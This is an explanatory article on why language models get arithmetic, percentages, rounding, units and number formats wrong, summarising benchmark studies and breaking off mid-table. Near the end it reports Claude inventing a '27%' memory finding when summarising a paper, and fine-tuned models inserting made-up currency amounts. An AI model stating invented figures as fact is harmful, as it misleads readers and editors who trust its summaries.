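Addition is easier, but models also get it wrong when the numbers are long enough. In February 2026, Bie and colleagues at Google published a test that asked models "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Each model was given 10,000 sums, using 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and most models were already making a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones.

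Most of the wrong answers came from two mistakes that people also make on paper. One is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. Shift the first number one place to the left and the sum becomes

5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006

Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum like this one. A random answer would match this closely only about 0.002% of the time.

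The other mistake is a wrong carry when a column adds up to 9 or 10, right around the point where a 1 has to be carried. Suppose a council adds £3.4m to spending of £48.6m. The tenths add up to 10, so the total is £52.0m, but a model that misses the carry writes £51.0m. If the council adds £3.3m instead, the tenths add up to 9 and the total is £51.9m, but a model that carries anyway writes £52.9m. Bie and colleagues call these close carry errors and found them much more common than mistakes in columns where the carry was clear.

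| Model | Errors explained by misalignment or a close carry | More common of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | close carry |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | misalignment |

These percentages are shares of each model's errors, so they can't be used to compare the models' accuracy. Some of the other wrong answers were far too long, in a few cases by thousands of digits.

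Tokens explain part of the misalignment. GPT-5 groups digits in threes, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which left no short token at the end. When Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned two numbers, the most common shift was three places, or one whole token. For the Gemini models, which use one token per digit, it was one place. But models with single-digit tokens tended to misalign numbers more often overall.

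Bie and colleagues did not test numbers of different lengths, which are common in real documents. A three-digit tokenizer splits 3700000 into 370, 000 and 0, and 48600000 into 486, 000 and 00, so the pieces do not line up. They do line up when the numbers are written as 3,700,000 and 48,600,000. Earlier work on GPT-4, which Bie and colleagues cite, found that separators placed from the right improved its addition, so it makes sense to leave the commas in figures that a model will add.

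An editor is more likely to miss a wrong carry than a misalignment. Misalignment usually produces a total of the wrong size, which anyone who knows roughly what the council spends will notice. A wrong carry can produce a total of £51.0m instead of £52.0m, which looks reasonable.

### Two formulas for how errors build up

The simplest way to model these errors is to treat each risky step as a separate toss of a biased coin. If a calculation has n such steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability p, the chance that the whole answer is right is

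(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 20, the formula gives 82%. Bie and colleagues apply it to close carries, so n is the number of borderline columns, not digits. About one column in five is borderline, so a sum with 20 close carries is about 100 digits long. A three-digit sum has fewer than one on average.

The test of the formula used sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. If the errors are independent, the number of carries a model gets right before its first mistake should follow a particular curve. For several models it roughly did, most closely for Gemma 3 27B. Some models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry.

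Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reject independent errors and propose a curve with two parameters. In their account, a model's attention falls slightly on irrelevant tokens, and these small disturbances add up as the task gets longer. While the total stays below a threshold, the correct token still wins and the disturbance has no visible effect. Above it, the model writes a wrong token. For a task of length c, the accuracy is

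accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r measures the noise, and q is roughly the number of directions in which a plausible error can go. Γ is the gamma function, and γ is its incomplete version, which stops the same integral partway. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, this gives 98% at a length of 50 and 63% at a length of 100. The table compares it with the coin-toss formula, where p is chosen so that the two agree at a length of 50.

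| Length | Independent errors | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 100 | 96.4% | 63.2% |
| 200 | 92.9% | 22.1% |

Raju and Netrapalli ran about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning switched on. The tasks included addition, multiplication by 7,869 and reversing a list. Their curve fitted nearly all the results well. The fitted values imply that DeepSeek R1 adds 10-digit numbers correctly about 93% of the time and 19-digit numbers about half the time.

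The curve did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on plain addition at all, because the model's accuracy varied erratically. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for different lengths. When they made it follow one fixed procedure, the curve fitted. They also admit that they can't tell from the data how quickly the noise grows, because a version with slower growth than c² fitted about as well. They preferred c² because it gave values of q that were easier to interpret.

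The two formulas make different predictions for longer tasks. If errors are independent, every additional step has the same risk, but if noise accumulates, the model is almost perfect up to a certain length and then gets worse quickly. The evidence for each comes from a different kind of test. Bie and colleagues looked at where the first wrong carry occurred in sums with a fixed number of close carries, while Raju and Netrapalli measured how accuracy changed with length, counting every type of error. Both could be right if carries fail independently within one sum but p is higher in longer sums.

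Suppose the lengths in the table are the number of rows in a column to be added. If noise accumulates, the model has a 63% chance of adding 100 rows correctly in one pass, but a 96% chance of getting both subtotals right when the column is split into two blocks of 50. If errors are independent, the chance is 96% either way. Splitting the column takes little effort, so it is worth doing even without knowing which formula is correct.

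Raju and Netrapalli also reduced the noise by changing the prompt. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn each number into a polynomial, so that 34 became 3x + 4 and every digit was labeled with its place. With this method, Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary prompt. Labeling the rows of a budget might help similarly, though Raju and Netrapalli did not test that.

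### The effect of reasoning effort

In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) measured how much reasoning helps. They tested eight models on 500 problems per task, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, and first published the results in October 2025. They told the models not to use a calculator or write code, and counted an answer as right only if its first 15 significant digits were correct.

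| Task | GPT-5, minimal effort | GPT-5, maximal effort | Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal | Gemini 2.5 Pro, maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 98.4% | 82.2% | 91.0% |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% | 20.6% | 42.2% |
| Division | 6.6% | 91.4% | 21.8% | 48.0% |
| Mean | 33.2% | 73.8% | 55.8% | 67.6% |
| Standard deviation | 3.8% | 34.4% | 4.4% | 8.8% |

GPT-5 got one in seven multiplications right at minimal effort, using about 21 tokens on each, and nearly all of them right at maximal effort, using about 8,700. But more tokens do not guarantee a better answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro used nearly 12,000 and got fewer than half right, while OpenAI's smaller GPT OSS 120B used about 1,800 and got 87.2% right. Kreitner and colleagues could not rule out that some of the commercial models used a calculator anyway, so they treat the scores as upper limits.

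Written working keeps intermediate results in the context, and Raju and Netrapalli suggest that it may also remove small disturbances in the model's calculation. Whenever the model writes a digit, it has to choose one, and if it chooses the right one, the disturbance behind that choice disappears.

Few editors need 15 digits. Kreitner and colleagues also counted how many digits were correct before the first error. Going by their averages, GPT-5's wrong multiplications at minimal effort had about three correct leading digits, and its wrong standard deviations at maximal effort had about nine. Many of those answers would still be right after rounding to the precision of a news story, but because these are averages, some answers must have been much further out.

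### From the working to the final answer

After writing out its working, the model still has to state the answer. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) studied this step in three small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, using 500 school-level word problems. The final answer matched the last number in the working in 96–97% of cases, and more than 90% of the time even when the answer was wrong.

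To test whether the models were simply copying that number, Liu took correct solutions and replaced the final result with a wrong number. The earlier steps were still right, but accuracy fell to 8% for Qwen and Llama and 1% for Gemma. When Liu removed the last number, Qwen got 40% right. It could finish some of the calculations itself, but did not do so when there was a number to copy.

Qwen copied a wrong number 89% of the time when it came after "the answer is", but only 21% of the time when it came after "Note:". Suppose a small model works out that the council's budget rose 7.6%, then adds that the largest department's rose 13.2%. If the last remark reads like a conclusion, the model may give 13.2% as the rise in the whole budget.

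Larger models were harder to mislead. Qwen2.5-7B copied the wrong number 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B between 4.5% and 32%, depending on the kind of wrong number. Liu tested only two models of this size and none of the leading commercial models, so it is unclear how often the commercial ones make this mistake. When the working is visible, readers can easily check for the mistake by comparing the stated answer with the line that should have produced it.

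### Newer models

Most of the commercial models in these experiments are now out of date. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5, Anthropic has replaced Claude Opus 4.1, and Google has released newer versions of Gemini than 2.5. By October 2026, researchers were testing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as in *FrontierMat* (2026), a materials science benchmark. The error rates above are therefore poor estimates for current models, but carries and long multiplications are still difficult, for the same reasons, for any model that writes from left to right.

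*LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by the developer sanand0 (2025), shows how quickly models have improved at multiplication. It gave models seven problems, five times each, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025, no model solved the last one. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got only 10, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good arithmetic.

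The test is small, with 35 answers to only seven different problems. Even if the answers were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of about 8%. The comparison with 2025 is also imperfect, because the first version had the wrong expected answer to the hardest problem. The JavaScript code used to calculate it had rounded the 18-digit result, and sanand0 did not rerun the older models.

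By June 2026, the best models could multiply numbers far longer than any in a council budget. The main risk for an editor is a figure that the model produced without any working. Most models reached 90% on three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, which still leaves one answer in ten wrong, and dividing 3.7 by 48.6 mid-sentence is a calculation of roughly that size. If a percentage appears in a draft with no working, the editor should redo the division.

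## Percentages, rounding, units and number formats

Most conversions editors ask for take only one or two steps of arithmetic, on numbers much shorter than those that tend to produce carrying errors. But the model also has to divide by the right total, round at the right step and keep track of the unit.

### Percentage change and percentage points

A percentage change is the difference divided by the starting value:

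percentage change = (new − old) ÷ old × 100

The base therefore depends on the direction of the change. The council's budget rose 7.6%, but reversing the rise a year later would take a cut of only 7.1%, because the cut would start from £52.3m. If a writer reused the 7.6% for the cut, the budget would fall to £48.3m, below its original level.

Models can also calculate a ratio and fail to convert it to a percentage. *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2025) groups together errors on questions about percentage changes in company accounts, where two formulas differ only in the final multiplication by 100. One gives 0.076 and the other 7.6. An editor would probably doubt that a budget rose by only 0.076%, but could easily miss a 50% rise reported as 0.5%.

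If the figures are already percentages, the difference between them is in percentage points. The largest department's budget gives three correct answers to "how much did it go up?":

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in its spending | (21.4 − 18.9) ÷ 18.9 | 13.2% |
| Rise in its share of the budget | 40.9 − 38.9 | 2.0 percentage points |
| Relative rise in its share | (40.92 − 38.89) ÷ 38.89 | 5.2% |

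The usual error is to write that a share rose 2 per cent when it rose 2 percentage points. A model can introduce this error by shortening "percentage points" to "per cent" when it tightens a sentence. The digits are still right, so an editor who checks only the digits will miss it.

### Rounding

The rule is to keep the full values until the end and round once. Calculating the relative rise from the rounded shares, 40.9 and 38.9, gives 5.1% instead of 5.2%. Rounding twice can cause larger errors. A grant of £2.46m is £2m to the nearest million, but it becomes £3m if one draft rounds it to £2.5m and the next rounds that to the nearest million.

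The council had also rounded its own figures, so the budget's true growth could be anywhere between 7.4% and 7.8%, and the relative rise in the department's share between about 4.5% and 6%. "About 5%" would describe the rise in the share better than 5.1% or 5.2%, and 7.61% would be too precise for the budget's growth.

Rounded shares don't always add up to 100. The four departments' shares happen to, at 41%, 28%, 18% and 13%. But suppose the largest department splits its £21.4m into £10.0m, £5.7m and £5.7m. The shares are 46.7%, 26.6% and 26.6%, which round to 47%, 27% and 27% and add up to 101%. A model asked to check the total may "fix" it by changing one 27 to 26, which makes a correct figure wrong. A note that the figures may not add up because of rounding is the better fix. (An extra decimal place doesn't help here, since the total is then 99.9%.)

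### The ORCA benchmark

*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues) tested five AI systems on 500 everyday calculations in October 2025, through their ordinary web interfaces. The questions covered subjects such as finance, health, construction, physics and statistics. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63.0% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. The systems scored between 59.9% and 83.0% in mathematics and conversions, higher than in most subjects, and all scored below 44% in physics.

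The researchers attributed 34.7% of the wrong answers to rounding or precision errors, 33.4% to calculation errors, 13.4% to wrong formulas and 11.8% to wrong assumptions. They recorded practically no unit errors, but they may have labelled some as wrong assumptions, because their example of a wrong assumption is a gas calculation that doesn't convert the temperature to kelvins.

The researchers counted an answer as right only if, after rounding, it exactly matched the figure an online calculator displayed. They accepted equivalent units and gave a system one chance to add more decimals if it had given too few.

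In one clear rounding error, Gemini calculated a body mass index of 31.874 and reported it as 31.8 instead of 31.9. Other cases are less clear. When asked what $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% with weekly compounding, DeepSeek answered $53,890.45 instead of $53,892.27. The researchers labelled the $1.82 difference a precision or rounding issue, but rounding the final answer to the nearest cent can't produce that large a difference. DeepSeek must have rounded too early or miscalculated. The error is about 0.003%, which would be harmless if the answer were given as "about $54,000" but unacceptable on a bank statement.

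The marking is fair for figures that will be printed to the last digit, but it is a harsh test of whether an answer is useful. Even if every rounding error counted as correct, the average score would rise only from about 54% to about 70%, so most of the failures have other causes.

Four of the seven authors belong to the research team of Omni Calculator, the company whose calculators supplied the reference answers, and a fifth uses a company email address. The paper recommends using dedicated engines for exact computation, which is sensible advice but also in the company's interest. The authors left out the most trivial questions and built each remaining one around an Omni calculator, so when a question was open to interpretation, the calculator's interpretation counted as correct. The scores are best read as results for systems that are now a year old on fairly awkward questions.

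Marking can distort a score much more than this. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) gave five models 1,000 addition problems with the inputs in scientific notation. The marking program didn't recognise answers such as 1.494 × 10⁴, so GPT-OSS-20B scored 1.7%. Once the program could recognise them, the same answers scored 98.8%.

### Units and currencies

Converting a quantity means changing both the number and the unit, and the usual error is to change only one. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a Danish translation of a legal question in which a 200-acre plot became 200 hectares instead of 81.

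Atta-Duncan found the same mistake in Mistral Small 4. Asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 cm each, it correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3. On 1,000 problems, its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9% when the inputs were in smaller units than the answer. Of its 301 errors, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. The other four systems got at least 97% right. Mistral had reasoning switched off and typically answered in 11 tokens, which left little room to write out a conversion.

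A model may miss a unit error that is already in its working. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports an experiment in which errors were planted in models' step-by-step reasoning. Models often checked their work or backtracked after wrong arithmetic, but wrong units frequently carried through to the answer. GPT-4o mini used a planted value in its later steps, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was largely unaffected.

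Converting a value twice can cause as large an error as not converting it. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads values off published graphs. One graph showed the square of the quantity the researchers wanted, so the values had to be converted by taking the square root. Sometimes both the model and the program that received its output did this, and sometimes neither did. Either way, the result was off by a factor of about 100 million. The researchers now have the model report the values as plotted, and the program converts them once, after checking that their size is plausible. The error on that graph fell to about 10%.

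Currency conversion also needs a rate, a direction and a date. At €1.15 to the pound, £48.6m is €55.9m, and a model that divides instead of multiplying gets €42.3m. The date matters most when a text compares two years. If the pound was worth €1.20 last year and €1.15 this year, a budget that rose 7.6% in pounds might rise only 3.1% in euros, from €58.3m to €60.1m. For a story about the council, the writer should calculate the growth in pounds or use one rate for both years.

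Models are also worse at recalling amounts in less common currencies. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025), seven open models averaged 62.5% on questions about fiscal data in US dollars, 53.1% in euros, 46.8% in pounds and 1.3% in Uzbek som. These scores depend on both recall and conversion, so it is safer to give the model the original amount and the exchange rate.

### Comparing numbers in different notations

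Different notations make numbers harder to compare. For example, £0.05bn is £1.4m more than £48.6m, but this would be easier to see if both were in millions. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked language models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation. With mixed notation, seven small models got 50–70% right, where guessing would get 50%, and GPT-4.1 got 94.2%.

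The researchers then looked for the answer inside the small models with a probe, a simple formula trained to read one fact from a model's internal values. If h is the list of values at the last token of the question, the probe calculates

probability that the first number is larger = σ(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. After training on 8,000 pairs of numbers, the probes were right on 93.5–98.9% of new pairs. For Mistral-7B, the probe scored 96.4% while the model's own answers scored 50.0%. Another probe recovered the size of each number with a typical error of 2.3%, though this rose to 19% for numbers in real scientific papers.

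The models therefore encoded the information, but their answers mostly failed to reflect it. The comparison favors the probe, because it was trained on 8,000 pairs and the model had a single example in its prompt. Llama-2 chose whichever position had held the right answer in that example. A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information that the probe finds. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same pairs, their average rose from 57.3% to 91.6%. Adding the probe's errors to the training objective raised it to 94.8%.

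Units cause similar trouble. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked small Qwen and Olmo models to compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The models did well when the quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close. Their choices were easier to predict from two separate cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, than from the true difference, so they didn't seem to convert both quantities to a common unit. In this example the cues conflict, because 110 is larger than 1.2 but a metre is larger than a centimetre. Among close pairs of lengths, the two cues explained 76% of the variation in one model's preferences, and the true difference explained 2%.

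All of these models answered without reasoning first, so a current model that writes out the conversion should do better. Even so, putting both figures in the same unit and notation before asking which is larger takes little effort.

### Millions, billions and East Asian units

English has a new word for every three zeros (thousand, million, billion), while Chinese and Japanese have one for every four. The Chinese 万 is 10,000 and 亿 is 100 million, so £48.6m is 4,860万 and £1bn is 10亿. Because the units don't match, the typical error is a factor of ten or more.

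People make these mistakes too. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, classified 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Of these, 79 concerned numbers, including 15 errors of scale and 11 of unit or period. One article had "2 tons" instead of "20,000 tons", a difference of one character in Japanese.

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, tested nine open models on numbers in business texts in Chinese and English. A translation passed if its number matched any listed form, so "143 million" and "143,000,000" were both acceptable. The table shows the average share that passed.

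| Type of number | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Large units | 81.9% | 78.0% |
| Formulas | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| Ratios | 88.5% | 96.9% |
| Ranges | 90.9% | 89.4% |
| Fractions | 92.0% | 81.1% |
| Special formats (e.g. "three-fold") | 93.1% | 87.1% |
| Negative numbers | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| Ordinals | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Identifiers and other number strings | 97.0% | 98.6% |
| Decimals | 98.8% | 99.2% |

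Models did best on numbers they could mostly copy and worst on those they had to convert. The averages hide large differences between models. On large units from Chinese to English, BLOOMZ scored 11.1% and GLM-4-9B-Chat scored 98.9%. Without BLOOMZ, the average would be 86%. Some types of number had few examples, with only 19 formulas in one translation direction.

One test sentence gave a company's revenue as 1000亿 dollars, which is $100bn. Llama 3.1 8B translated this as $10bn. The largest Llama got the revenue right but turned assets of $350bn into $3.5 trillion. Google Translate got every number right but dropped the words "net profit", so the $50m profit read like revenue.

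Tang and colleagues tested three ways to reduce errors with large units on three of the weaker models. On English to Chinese, stating the conversion rules in the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 74.3% to 76.8%, and asking it to work step by step raised it to 80.7%. Even with the rule "1 billion = 10亿" in the prompt, the model turned 1000亿 (100 billion) into $1 trillion. In the third method, post-editing, a model picked out each number and its translation, then ordinary software converted both into digits and replaced any translation that didn't match. This raised the score to 95.6%, and results across the three models and both directions were 93–96%.

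### Decimal points, dates and times

German swaps the comma and the point, so 48,600,000 becomes 48.600.000 and 48.6 becomes 48,6. A translator who leaves 123.456 unchanged makes it a thousand times too large when translating into German, or too small when translating into English. Number words can also cause errors, since a German *Billion* is a thousand English billions.

*Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (Kaye, 2026) tested five small models on times, dates and numbers in English and German texts. Each answer could earn one point for the right value and one for the local format. The best model, Qwen3-4B, scored 92% on numbers, 81% on dates and 73% on times when translating directly into German. Errors included turning 14 Uhr (2 pm) into 2:30 pm and dropping the day from a date. Some correct dates also lost marks because the model spelled them out in words.

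Averaged over all five models, direct translation scored 50.3%, and stating the formatting rules in the prompt raised this to 53.3%. Kaye calls the gain statistically significant, but its p-value of 0.0106 is above the paper's own threshold of 0.0083. The gain met the threshold only in a second run, where the prompt also named the locale. Step-by-step prompting scored 40.2% and post-editing 26.9%.

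This looks like the opposite of what Tang and colleagues found, but how well post-editing works seems to depend on the program that does the converting. Tang and colleagues used software written to convert Chinese numerals, while Kaye passed every value, including plain numbers, through a program for reading dates. With Kaye's post-editing, Qwen3-4B's score for numbers fell to about 50%, as it would if most answers kept one of their two points. Two of Kaye's models also tended to return the example from the prompt instead of the values in the text.

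Models may follow a number format better when shown examples than when told the rules. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, gave models arithmetic problems in six number formats and asked for answers in the same format. The hardest format was the one that swaps the comma and the point, as German does. Telling the models which separators to expect made almost no difference, but two worked examples raised accuracy by 20–60%. An editor who wants German formatting should show the model a couple of converted figures as well as describing the style.

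### When the instruction has more than one answer

Some of the failures above are errors under any interpretation, such as adding up 11 boards of 330 cm to get 3,630 metres, or equating 1000亿 with $10bn. In one ORCA question, ChatGPT-5 gave the odds of matching five of six lottery balls as 1 in 401,397, when they were 1 in 520,521. A calculator or conversion program can prevent errors like these if the model gives it the right inputs.

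In other cases, the request leaves out something that determines the answer.

| Request | What it leaves open | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the department's share rise? | percent or points | 5.2% or 2.0 points |
| Round £2.5m to the nearest million | what to do with halves | £3m or £2m |
| Write 3/7/1986 in words | British or American order | 3 July or 7 March |
| Translate "2 miles" into Danish | whether to convert, and how precisely | 2 miles, 3 km or 3.2 km |

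Even software can differ in how it rounds halves. Schools usually teach people to round them up, but Python's built-in `round()` function rounds 2.5 to 2, the nearest even number.

In one ORCA question, a 35-year-old has $40,000 and saves $500 a month until age 67 at 7%, compounded annually. The expected final balance was $1,009,919.76, and Grok's answer was $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues attribute the difference to a slip in the growth of the original $40,000, but that slip accounts for less than $50 of the $46,000 gap. Grok's figure is correct to the cent if each year's savings go in at the start of the year, and the expected one is correct if they go in at the end. The question doesn't specify which, so better arithmetic wouldn't have settled it. If a model states its assumption next to the figure, an editor can check that assumption.

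## Why an extracted figure is more reliable than a derived one

To extract a figure, a model has to find it in the source and copy it. To derive one, it has to read the input numbers, choose the operation, compute the result and write the answer. Any of these steps can fail, so a derived figure has more ways to be wrong. It is also harder to check, because a program can search the council's document for £48.6m but not for a growth rate that the council never printed.

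### How the risks multiply

The table follows the council's growth rate through the five steps. The success rates are illustrative, not measured.

| Step | For the 7.6% growth rate | Assumed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Read the first operand | £52.3m | 99.9% |
| Read the second operand | £48.6m | 99.9% |
| Choose the operation | divide the rise by last year's total | 98% |
| Compute | 3.7 ÷ 48.6 = 0.076 | 99% |
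| Write the answer | 7.6% | 99.9% |

The chance that all five succeed is

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.967

The model therefore gets a derived figure right 96.7% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a copied one. The gap matters more when a story has many figures. Twelve copied figures are all correct 98.8% of the time (0.999¹²), while twelve derived figures are all correct only 67% of the time.

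Choosing the wrong operation lowers accuracy more than arithmetic mistakes do here. A perfect calculator would raise accuracy from 67% to only 76%, while choosing the right operation 99.9% of the time would raise it to 84%, even with the same imperfect arithmetic.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a model that mistakes last year's total for this year's will get every percentage based on that total wrong. Errors then cluster, so fewer stories contain errors than the formula predicts, but the affected stories contain more of them.

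*From Scores to Steps* (2025) grades medical calculations in much the same way. It checks the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer in order, and counts a step as correct only if the one before it was.

### Models read the digits and still get the product wrong

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* tests reading and computing separately. The researchers gave models the same 10,000 multiplication problems as text, as images and, where possible, as audio. The models scored above 99% in every form on separate checks of whether they had perceived the numbers correctly, but their products were often wrong, and more often as the numbers got longer.

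The researchers measure difficulty with a quantity they call arithmetic load:

C = total number of digits × number of non-zero digits

Both counts are totals across the two numbers. The load is 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36 and 4 × 3 = 12 for 47 × 60, because a zero leaves less to multiply. The measure ignores carries, so it is only a rough guide to how many small steps a multiplication takes.

With typed numerals, accuracy fell to 50% at a load of about 53 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 69 for GPT-5.4 and 74 for Qwen3-VL-235B. Two four-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 64. For most models, images of numerals gave similar results to typed ones. Images of numbers written out in words were harder for some models. Grok 4.20's accuracy, for example, fell to 50% at a load of 51 instead of 70.

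The fitted curves also give estimates for smaller calculations. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with typed numerals, the curve is

accuracy = σ(6.79 − 0.127C)

where σ is the same squeezing function as in the number probes. Suppose the model has to work out the yearly cost of a contract at £1,275 a month. The load of 1,275 × 12 is 36, which gives an accuracy of 90%. The curve for GPT-5.4 gives 99.5%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100. It began to make them at around 360, the load of a problem with two ten-digit numbers, but it used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models. A strong model that writes out its working should therefore rarely make computing mistakes in an editor's arithmetic. The reading test was easier than finding the right two numbers in a long budget document, since each problem contained only two numbers and the images were clean.

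### Reading depends least on the strength of the model

In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) looked for where models go wrong in solving word problems. They turned 100 school-level problems into templates in 15 languages and varied the details to produce 30,000 versions. Each template marks the steps of its solution, so a program could search a model's response for the operands and intermediate results, and score the final answer separately.

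The advantage of a well-resourced language grew at each stage of the calculation. If a language was one standard deviation better represented on the web, the odds of finding an operand in the response were over a third higher, the odds of finding an intermediate result were over 50% higher, and the odds of a correct final answer more than doubled. The pattern was stronger for model size. A model nearly four times as large had about 1.6 times the odds on operands, 2.5 times on intermediate results and 6.6 times on final answers.

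Weaker models therefore fall behind mostly after they have read the numbers. The test for reading is lenient, though, because an operand counts wherever it appears in the response, even if the model then misuses it. Some of the loss at the last stage also comes from formatting errors in the fifth step, writing the answer. Models put their answer in the requested box 94.5% of the time in German but only 77.1% in Marathi, and the program marked any answer it couldn't find as wrong.

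### The same fact, printed or worked out

Clinical trial reports allow a fair comparison because some print the total number of patients and others give only the number in each treatment group. In *Beyond human gold standards*, Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025) had models find the total in 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology trials. Individual models were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate when they had to add up the groups. The illustrative rates above give a gap of 3.2 points, which is about right for an easy sum.

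Human reviewers working alone were 23 points less accurate when they had to calculate the total. Derived figures are evidently harder for people too, and an editor who re-adds a column in a hurry may do worse than the model did.

Other studies compare different questions about the same data. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, tested 17 models on hospital patients' vital signs. Most models scored above 85% when asked to report one measurement, such as the heart rate at a given time, but some scored below 15% when asked to find the highest reading or count the abnormal ones.

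*FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, on 24 synthetic private equity spreadsheets. The questions ranged from looking up a single value to finding the median of a ratio that the model first had to calculate, and numerical answers within 5% counted as correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall accuracy, at 82.4%. Average accuracy across the ten model configurations was 86.2% on the easiest file but 48.6% on the largest, which listed 152 companies in eight funds.

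Neither result shows that arithmetic was the problem, because a count or a total requires reading many more figures than a lookup, and a larger file has more figures to search through. If a model reads each figure correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of reading all ten figures in a set correctly. Reading errors alone could therefore greatly reduce accuracy. Whether the errors come from reading or arithmetic, a total is riskier for an editor than a single extracted figure, because misreading any figure in it can make it wrong.

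### What a "calculation error" can hide

In *FinAuditing*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models to give both a figure as reported in a US company filing and the figure implied by the filing's own accounting relationships. No model got both right in more than 13.86% of cases. For most models, calculation errors made up 70–83% of the failures and extraction errors about 10–27%. This looks like strong evidence that models are much better at extracting figures than at calculating them.

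A later contest using the same task casts doubt on that reading. Beskorovainyi (2026) examined its results in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*. The best systems scored 97.79%. The judge checks the reported value first, and if it accepts that value, any remaining failure counts as a calculation error. But some cases need no calculation. When a company has reported a negative amount for something that can't be negative, the expected answer is the same number with the sign reversed, as it was in all 110 such cases with published answers.

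One of the two joint winners made 14 errors on cases of this kind, where there was nothing to calculate. The judge had labelled all but three of its errors as calculation errors, so at least 11 of its 12 "calculation errors" were on these cases. For the other winner, it was at least 12 of 13. These systems had taken the wrong fact from the filing or applied the wrong method. These counts depend on the unpublished answers following the same pattern as the published ones, which seems a safe assumption given how the rule works.

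Beskorovainyi also found that 132 of the contest's 332 practice cases did not contain the figure the question asked for. The practice cases came from the same collection as the original benchmark, so missing figures may partly explain the low scores on that benchmark.

The strongest systems seem to choose the wrong numbers more often than they miscalculate. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) lists wrong numerators and denominators among the common errors in models' answers about business documents.

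### Figures with no source

A model can also write a figure that it neither copied nor calculated. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude to summarise a paper Illingworth had co-written. Claude wrote that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was actually a qualitative study of poems that two community groups wrote about environmental change. It did not examine memory or contain the figure 27%. Illingworth points out that such a precise figure makes a sentence feel checked, and that only a co-author would have noticed the error.

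Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, produced many such inventions. They fine-tuned one version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 examples of financial writing, and another on the same examples plus 2,500 financial questions and calculations. Each version then summarised 240 financial texts, half of which contained no absolute amounts.

| Version | Summaries with an invented currency amount | When the text had no amounts |
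|---|---|---|
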